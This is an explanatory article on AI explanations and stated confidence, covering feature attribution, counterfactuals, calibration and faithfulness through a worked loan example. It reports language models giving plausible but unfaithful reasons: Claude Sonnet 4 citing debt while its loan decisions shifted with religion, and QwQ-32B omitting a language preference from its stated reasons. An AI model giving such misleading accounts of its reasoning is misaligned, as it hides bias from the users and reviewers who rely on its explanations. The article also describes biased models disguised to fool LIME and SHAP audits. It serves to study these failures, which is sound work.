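# AI explanations and stated confidence: how they are produced, how far they can be trusted, and whether they expose bias and false assumptions

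## What an explanation and a stated confidence should tell the user

AI systems that recommend, classify or answer questions can give an explanation and a stated level of confidence along with each answer. The explanation may be a ranking of inputs, a description of what would have led to a different result, or a few sentences of reasons. The confidence may be a percentage or a phrase such as "probably". Researchers have built both features for conventional prediction models, which turn a fixed list of inputs into a score, and for language models, which write text. People use these outputs to decide whether to accept an answer, and they often assume the outputs contain more information than they do.

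Suppose a lender uses a model that estimates, from an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. The lender uses this probability as a score and refuses anyone below 0.50. One applicant with a low income, high debt and missed payments scores 0.30, so the lender refuses her. A reference applicant without these problems scores 0.80.

The refused applicant might want to know which inputs mattered. A *feature attribution* gives a number for each input, showing how much it pushed the output up or down. Here it would divide the drop from 0.80 to 0.30 among income, debt and missed payments. US credit law has long required a less precise explanation. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), a lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal,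 in practice no more than four. The lender can write just "length of residence", without explaining how or why that counted against the applicant.

She might care more about what would have changed the decision. A *counterfactual* can show her this. It is a changed version of the input, used to see or say how the output would differ. For example, if she had earned $5,000 more, the lender would have approved the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought the idea into the debate over European data protection law, held that an ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible. The input that mattered most can easily differ from the one to change. Missed payments may account for most of her low score, but she cannot undo them, while paying off one debt might be enough to get the loan approved. Barocas and his co-authors argue that principal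 reasons serve to justify a decision, while counterfactuals help someone get a better one next time.

The lender's scoring model returns only a number, so any text in the refusal letter comes from the lender's staff or other software. A language model acting as loan officer can generate a *self-explanation*, meaning its own reasons for the answer it gave. Those reasons may not match what an attribution or a counterfactual would show.

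Last, she might ask how sure the system is. The score of 0.30 is a probability of repayment, so if the refusal amounts to a prediction that she will not repay, the model's confidence in that prediction is 0.70. That figure doesn't explain why the model gave her that score. It also doesn't determine the decision, because a lender with a cut-off of 0.25 would have granted the loan on the same score.

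### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths were set in training. The numbers that pass through the layers are called *activations*, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes as long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace* (most papers call it a chain of thought), which is step-by-step text that precedes the final answer. The trace can improve the answer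 because the model reads its earlier steps as it continues. But the trace consists of tokens, like any other output, and is not a direct record of the activations.

Language models are trained in two broad stages, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a "base model" that continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through post-training, answered in two sentences.

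Much of post-training works by reward. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. In another, a program checks the result, for instance by matching it to a known solution or running the code. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero using only automatic rewards for correct answers and the right format. The full R1 model later also received preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

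Neither kind of reward tests whether an explanation shows how the model reached its answer, because a human rater cannot see that process and a program can check a sum without reading the reasons. Rewards can also distort stated confidence, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and reward models learn that preference, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to grading. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that gives that answer.

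### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful explanation* correctly describes what led the system to its output. A *plausible explanation* is convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to separate the two clearly because they kept confusing them.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give an example close to the invented loan. They had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, decide on two applications with identical finances, which differed by one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. Both times its written reasons dwelt on the same debt-to-income ratio, which was an insurmountable concern in the rejection and something that creditworthiness outweighed in the approval. Religion appeared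 in neither set of reasons. Anyone who saw only the rejection would find it sensible, since lenders do worry about debt, but the debt was the same in both files and so cannot account for the difference. (A single reversal could be a fluke; the tilt held up over 2,500 applications.)

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may reach a wrong answer and still accurately explain how it got there. If the lender's model had relied heavily on the applicant's postcode and the explanation showed this, the lender might not like it, but it would be more useful to her than a plausible sentence about debt. The paper also questions whether self-explanations are especially likely to be accurate, because a language model writes its reasons by the same process as its answer, without access to information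 about that process. This is contested, and some experiments suggest that models do have some self-knowledge.

The harm from confusing plausibility with faithfulness depends on who is reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by reading an explanation carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

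An explanation should be faithful to how the model worked as well as useful to its users. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked.

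Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies to test whether an explanation is faithful to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness and lead to different verdicts. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If two patients differ only in age, and a model diagnoses heart disease in just one of them, a faithful explanation ought to mention age. No explanation method is likely to pass every such test, because explanations simplify and will therefore be wrong for some inputs. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg called for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

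### What a confidence figure can be right about

*Stated confidence* is the probability, or a word such as "probably", that a system attaches to its own answer. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. If the lender's model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 applicants who score 0.30 would repay, although the lender can check this only by lending to some of them. Because calibration describes a large group of answers, the lender can't tell from even a perfectly calibrated 0.30 whether a particular applicant would repay.

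*Discrimination of confidence* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is unrelated to discrimination against people. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models in African languages, treats it as ranking, meaning whether right answers receive higher confidence figures than wrong ones, regardless of how many answers are right overall.

A system can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a user find the wrong answers. A system that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 separates them perfectly, but a user who took 0.98 at face value would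 be badly misled.

When a model's confidence does not separate right answers well from wrong ones, *abstention* (declining to answer or saying that it does not know) means losing many right answers. Yona and her co-authors simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding the less confident answers also discarded 52% of the right ones. They suspect that developers are mostly unwilling to accept this loss, which would explain why current models still answer when they should not.

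*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A loan officer overrelies on the system when they confirm a mistaken refusal because the reasons read well or because the screen shows 95% confidence. Better calibration would address only the second cause.

### Two senses of bias

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a consistent shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. By this definition, the lender's model has a bias against missed payments, which the lender presumably intended. Bias can also mean unfair treatment, such as refusing people because of their religion.

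An experiment can establish bias in the first sense by changing one attribute, holding the rest fixed, and counting how often the decision changes. Showing that the bias is unfair also requires a judgement about the task and often about the law. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models on hiring decisions and found that one, QwQ-32B, favoured candidates with better Spanish. That preference might be reasonable for a job with Spanish-speaking customers but hard to defend for a job without them.

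QwQ-32B also left Spanish out of its stated reasons, whereas the other six models cited it. An *unmentioned bias*, which papers call unverbalized bias, is a systematic influence on decisions that the model does not cite among its reasons. An unmentioned influence is not necessarily unfair, and refusing an applicant because of their religion is unfair even when the model states that reason. Unmentioned influences are a practical concern because a reviewer who relies on the stated reasons will never think to look for them.

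### Where unsupported assumptions come in

A question contains a *false premise*, also called a false presupposition, when it takes something untrue for granted. Suppose the refused applicant asks a chatbot why the credit bureau turned down her loan, when in fact the lender made that decision and the bureau only supplied her payment record. If the chatbot lists reasons why credit bureaus reject loans, it has accepted the false premise, and she may spend a month writing to the wrong office.

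Explanation methods rest on assumptions of their own, even when the question is sound. An attribution compares the score of 0.30 with a reference, and the reference applicant at 0.80 is only one possible choice. Barocas and colleagues report that the official commentary on the US credit rules offers lenders two comparisons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These comparisons could give different reasons for the same refusal. Counterfactual advice to earn $5,000 more also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant gets the money by changing jobs, her length of employment drops to zero, and a model that uses it might refuse her again.

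Finally, the answer may include a claim with no evidence behind it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts the model gave three different dates, all wrong. This is usually called hallucination, though researchers define the word differently. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. Others use it for any statement not grounded in the training data or the prompt, even if it happens to be true. Yona and colleagues would limit it to errors stated without a suitable hedge, so a wrong date offered as a guess would not count.

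Explanations and confidence figures help much more with some of these three problems than with others. Low confidence might well have warned a reader not to trust the invented birthdays. But a faithful explanation of the chatbot's reply about credit bureaus could describe exactly how the model handled the question without addressing the mistaken premise. And no probability attached to the loan decision covers the lender's choice of whom to compare the applicant with.

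## Ranking the inputs that led to a decision

The refused applicant scored 0.50 below the reference applicant. If the model added up separate penalties for income, debt and missed payments, the lender could get each input's share of that gap directly from the model. Many models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so attribution methods change the inputs, record how the score changes and summarize the results as one number per input.

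Suppose the lender runs its model on every mixture of the two applicants:

| Facts taken from the refused applicant (the rest come from the reference applicant) | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Income | 0.70 |
| Debt | 0.50 |
| Missed payments | 0.60 |
| Income and debt | 0.40 |
| Income and missed payments | 0.50 |
| Debt and missed payments | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.30 |

High debt alone lowers the score by 0.30, and missed payments alone lower it by 0.20. Together they lower it by only 0.40, so their effects overlap by 0.10. There is no single correct way to divide that overlap between the two inputs. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, three widely used methods, can each divide it differently.

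### LIME: fitting a simple model near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, on the assumption that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and LIME usually keeps only a few so that a person can understand them.

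Ranking the inputs can be very useful for finding out when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. One classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

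In the loan case, "deleting" a fact means replacing its value with the reference applicant's. If LIME gives almost all the weight to mixtures that differ from the refused applicant in one fact, it scores income at −0.10, debt at −0.20 and missed payments at −0.10. If it weights all eight mixtures equally, income stays at −0.10, but debt becomes −0.25 and missed payments −0.15. So the width of the neighbourhood, a software setting, determines whether LIME ranks missed payments above income or level with it.

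Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be too irregular, even near the case being explained, for any weighted sum to describe it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits and showing the user the result. The fit also depends on which copies the software randomly draws, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's output.

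### Shapley values and SHAP: averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. To apply it here, start from the reference applicant and switch the facts to the refused applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the score moves at each step. Then repeat this for every possible order and average:

| Order of switching | Income | Debt | Missed payments |
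|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.10** | **−0.25** | **−0.15** |

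Whichever of debt and missed payments comes second gets the smaller penalty, so averaging splits the overlap equally between them. The three values add up to −0.50, the whole difference. In general, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all inputs, and *v(S)* is the score when only the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values. The bracketed term is the change in the score from adding input *i* to *S*, and the fraction is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

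*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the main argument for Shapley values is that no other attribution method has four attractive properties at once. The values add up to the total. Inputs that play identical roles get equal values, and an input that never changes anything gets zero. Adding two models together also adds their attributions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is built on this idea. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from a background sample of other people and averages the results. The number of combinations of real and filled-in values doubles with each extra input and passes a million at 20, so the software normally tests only some of them. The paper also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley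 values if it weights the altered copies in a particular way.

### Integrated gradients: following a path from the reference

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for neural networks. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the case itself can mislead, because the output may have levelled off there: a model may have responded strongly to the first $20,000 of debt and not at all to the next dollar. Integrated gradients therefore moves in a straight line from a reference input *x′* to the actual input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the input moved:

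$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the model and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. These attributions also add up to the difference in output between the two. Computing them takes only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even about a very simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers. When the numbers go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits the first number with the whole rise, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values give each number half the credit, because the output doesn't change until both numbers have. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat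 subjective". They had originally claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet certain conditions, but that claim turned out to have counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives other sets of conditions that do single it out.

### Assumptions the user rarely sees

The biggest assumption in the loan calculation is the reference applicant. Suppose the lender instead picks a reference applicant who has the same high debt, but a good income and no missed payments. That person scores 0.50, exactly the cut-off, so there is now a difference of only 0.20 to explain. Switching income lowers the score by 0.10 in either order, and so does switching missed payments:

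| Reference applicant | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, scores 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.50 |
| Same high debt, scores 0.50 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

Changing the comparison turns debt from the main reason for the refusal into no reason at all, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. Both calculations are correct. If a refusal letter lists the reasons without naming the comparison, the applicant cannot tell which comparison was used. Image models have the same problem. Integrated gradients usually compares an image with an all-black one, so black pixels get a score of zero even if the model recognised the object by its black parts.

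SHAP's attributions also depend on how it fills in missing inputs. The original definition draws their values only from people who share the known inputs. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most common software draws them from everyone, which treats the inputs as if they varied independently. This can create impossible applicants, such as one with no debt but a high debt-to-income ratio. The model was not trained on such cases, so its scores for them may mean little. Drawing only from similar people avoids this problem, but it can give a large attribution to an input the model ignores because that input is correlated with one the model uses.

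### Tests on scrambled and rigged models

If someone destroys what a model has learned, a faithful attribution should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. They made maps for a trained network, replaced its learned connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. Two methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps as before. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Plain gradients passed the test. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. A bird's outline remained visible in the map, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost immediately.

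A method can pass this test and still be wrong about the trained network. Failing it is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified, including integrated gradients, responded to the scrambling.

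Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) tested whether a dishonest developer could hide a biased model from these methods in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built one model that classified criminal defendants purely by race and another that classified German loan applicants purely by gender. They then disguised both by making them ignore race and gender on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. For the defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant decoy input first in every test case, and SHAP ranked an input other than race first in 84% of cases. For the loan applicants, the disguise worked in 91% of cases against LIME and 85% against SHAP.

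The version that fooled SHAP matched the original biased decisions for only 91% of defendants and 80% of loan applicants, and models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The experiment is not evidence that an honest lender's model would mislead anyone in this way. But the absence of race from a SHAP chart supplied by the lender is not enough reason for a regulator to clear a model. A fairness audit that counted the model's real decisions by race should have exposed the bias.

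### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

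The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on the German loan data, which has 20 inputs instead of seven, and worse still on news text. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions of a picture mattered, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

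Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In the loan case, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and Shapley values give different numbers because they measure different things, and few users know which they need. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that the methods agree more, and treating explanations as one signal alongside other checks. More agreement would spare users the choice, but methods that agree can still share a false assumption.

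### What attributions cannot guarantee

An attribution may not show how the score would change if an input changed, though people often read it that way. Even if low income lowered an applicant's score by 0.10, earning a little more might not raise it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the model can be flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, no rule for reading certain attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether a small increase in an input raises or lowers the score. The result covers every method whose attributions add up to the score's difference from the reference and, when a model simply sums a separate effect for each input, depend only on that input's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

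The proof relies on the distance between the applicant and the reference. The attribution depends on how the model behaves far from her, but she is asking about small changes to her own inputs. One can fix the model's behaviour near her and still give the attribution any value by adjusting the model further away. The −0.10 for income is therefore compatible with a score that rises, stays flat or falls when she earns another $1,000.

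This is a worst case, and the methods might be more reliable on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested the methods on them. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not contradict the claim that attributions correctly divide the difference from the reference.

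Anyone can still find out what a change would do by running the model on changed inputs. In one calculation with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive to them, without false alarms. That many runs takes little computation for a credit model. Counterfactual explanations also answer this kind of question directly.

Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers a credit model that uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Either one can become the main signal during training with little effect on accuracy, so the "principal reason" for a refusal may depend on the random numbers that started the training. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are interchangeable in this way, no method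 can rank them all, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after retraining. In the paper's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

SHAP correctly computes the values for each model, so Caraker and colleagues do not blame it for unstable rankings. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the order is unstable. This would suit a lender who wants to know what its data support, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, because only one of those models was used to refuse her.

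Other critics object to the definition of SHAP itself. Some facts are never needed to settle a prediction, because they belong to no minimal set of facts that would fix it. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) describes a zero score for such facts as a very natural condition and reports that SHAP breaks it. These facts can still shift the averages from which SHAP computes its scores. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, agree that current SHAP scores can mislead, but they argue for keeping Shapley values and defining the scores differently. Their definition still requires choosing a comparison.

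### Attribution for language models

For a language model, the inputs are the words or sentences of the prompt, and the output might be the probability of the reply it gave. Methods such as LIME and SHAP replace some of the words with blanks and measure how that probability changes. One number per word often misses the effect of words in combination, as in "not bad", where neither word has its usual effect. *SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that finds such combinations in inputs of up to about a thousand parts, but it needed around 20,000 runs of the model for an input of 100 parts.

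*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of model runs needed roughly tenfold. It narrows the search by using the fact that when a large combination of words matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. Across four datasets, its explanations predicted the model's output on inputs with some words blanked out about 15 to 25% better than the best method that gives each word a single score. SHAP's predictions were worse than always guessing the average output. The language models tested were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even ProxySPEX takes thousands of runs to explain one answer to a long prompt.

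Blanking out words also brings back the problem of unrealistic inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that an ordinary language model never learned what a missing word means. Its output on a text full of gaps may therefore reflect how it handles strange text rather than how much the missing words mattered.

The same methods have worked only moderately well so far when applied inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 features, which are patterns in a language model's activations, and then altered each one to measure the effect. The SHAP and integrated gradients scores partly predicted the size of the effect, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.28, but did not reliably predict its direction.

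### When a simple model removes the problem

Lundberg and Lee wrote that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Suppose the lender replaced its model with a scorecard that starts at 0.80 and subtracts 0.10 for low income, 0.30 for high debt and 0.20 for missed payments. The effects no longer overlap, so every order of switching the inputs gives the same result. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all return the scorecard's own penalties. Anyone can also work out how changing an input would affect the score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued on these grounds that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, such as scorecards, short decision trees and lists of rules, instead of explanations added afterwards.

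A lender using a scorecard still has to choose a reference applicant, because in a linear model each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by its distance from the reference value. Correlated inputs can also still swap ranks when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues found the most extreme case in Lasso, a common way of fitting small linear models, which can give all the weight to one of two correlated inputs and none to the other. A weighted sum of a thousand inputs is no easier to understand than a black box. But for a credit decision based on a dozen facts, a lender should at least check whether a simple model predicts repayment about as well before buying software to explain a complicated one.

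A scorecard can't write text, but developers can build part of its transparency into a language model. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B on text with words blanked out, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data. The model also passes much of its computation through labelled concepts. The contributions of these concepts and an unexplained remainder add up exactly to each output. Its average benchmark score came within about 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. However, the labels may be inexact. A concept labelled "sports" could also carry information about gender, and someone reading the explanation would see only "sports".

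## Saying what would have changed the decision

The table of scores can also tell the refused applicant what would have got her the loan. Starting from her own score of 0.30, she can look for changes that lift her to the lender's cut-off of 0.50:

| Facts brought to the reference applicant's level | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | Refused |
| Missed payments | 0.40 | Refused |
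| Debt | 0.50 | Approved |
| Income and missed payments | 0.50 | Approved |

The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had owed less, or if she had earned more and never missed a payment. These two explanations have no fact in common, so if the letter gave only one, her idea of what went wrong would depend heavily on which one it was.

Neither explanation follows from the attributions. Debt's Shapley value was zero when she was compared with someone who had the same high debt, yet lowering her debt is the only single change in the table that gets her the loan. The value was zero because the attribution accounts for the difference between two people, and these two owed the same amount, whereas the counterfactual shows what would move one person across the cut-off.

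### Searching for the smallest change

With three facts, anyone can check every combination, but a model with dozens of numerical inputs needs a search. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* sets this up by reversing the training process. In training, software holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model until its outputs are right. To find a counterfactual, it holds the model fixed and adjusts the example:

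$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *x′* is the changed version, *f* is the model and *y′* is the score she needs. The squared term penalises missing that score, and *d* penalises moving away from her real data. The software solves the problem for one value of λ, then repeatedly raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target. This search can get stuck on a poor answer, so the software starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

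Everything now depends on how *d* measures distance, because $1,000 of debt and one missed payment have no common unit. The article suggests this formula as a default:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, measures how far people in the data typically are from the median value of input *k*. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that input. The formula also tends to favour changing only a few inputs, which makes the result easier to explain.

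Suppose the refused applicant owes $30,000 more than the reference applicant, earns $10,000 less and has missed two payments. If the MADs are $10,000 for debt, $10,000 for income and two for missed payments, lowering her debt is a distance of 3. Changing income and missed payments together is a distance of 2, so the software reports that pair. If other people's debts in the lender's data varied twice as much, the distance for debt would fall to 1.5 and the software would report debt instead, even though her finances and the model were the same.

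The article's example is more extreme. A small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. The researchers looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the researchers measured the size of the changes by plain squared distance, the suggested grade average was 8.4, although US averages normally stop at about 4. The default formula left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9.

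The article acknowledges that the closest counterfactual may not be the most useful and recommends offering several. The loan applicant would then get both explanations. But someone still has to decide how many to show and which ones.

### Changing the input and changing one's life

Software can change one input and leave the others alone, but a person who changes jobs to earn more also changes her length of employment. The article also computes counterfactuals for a model of diabetes risk. In one of them, a woman would score 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. If she lowered her insulin by losing weight, her body mass index, which is another input to the model, would fall too, so her new score could be quite different from 0.51.

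The article gives two reasons for ignoring these connections. An accurate model of how such facts cause one another is very difficult to build, and one important use of counterfactuals is to help people find errors in their records, where one entry can be wrong without affecting the rest. An explanation can be valuable for finding errors even when it is useless as advice. The loan applicant, for instance, can dispute a missed payment that the credit bureau recorded by mistake, though the table shows that this correction alone would raise her score only to 0.40.

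For two Black law students, the software's proposed changes included being white. No student can make that change, but the proposal is evidence that the model's predictions for them depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, although the same model produced their predictions. So a counterfactual or SHAP chart that leaves out race does not rule out that the model uses it.

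Changing the score also doesn't necessarily change what it is supposed to predict. If the applicant moved her debt into a relative's name while still making the payments, the model might approve her, but she would be no more able to repay the new loan.

Finally, the advice applies to the model that made the decision. If the applicant spends a year paying off debt, the lender may have retrained the model or raised its cut-off by the time she reapplies. Advice based on the smallest change is especially fragile because it only just gets her to the cut-off. Both of her counterfactuals lead to a score of exactly 0.50, so neither would be enough if the cut-off rose to 0.55. A lender that wants its advice to be useful could build in a margin, which would require more of her, or promise to honour the advice for a fixed period.

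### Counterfactuals that language models write for themselves

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer. The model writes a counterfactual without any search, and the user may assume that this counterfactual reflects the model's actual cut-off. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7.

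The models judged whether a person earned over $50,000 from age and education, whether a house cost over $1.5 million from its size and number of rooms and floors, and whether a patient had heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each of these yes-or-no tasks had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one and, for any input, find the nearest one that got the opposite answer. They then asked the model to revise an input so that its answer would change. In one version of the request they didn't say how large the change should be, and in the other they asked for the smallest change and explained how to measure it.

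| Task | Proposed changes that flipped the answer, any size | Proposed changes that flipped the answer, smallest requested | Exact smallest change found, when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 89–100% | 10–67% | 4–32% |
| House price | 78–100% | 10–40% | 7–24% |
| Heart disease | 91–100% | 19–34% | 10–19% |

When the models could make changes of any size, they nearly always managed to flip their answer, but mostly by changing far more than they needed to. o3 succeeded every time, yet it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance, depending on the task. When it had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 would call this house expensive, but a seller learns almost nothing from it about the smallest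 change that would have been enough.

When models were asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, most of the changes they proposed were too small to alter it. This is worse than proposing too large a change, because a patient might follow the advice and still get the same prediction. The proposals that did work were usually very close to the smallest possible change.

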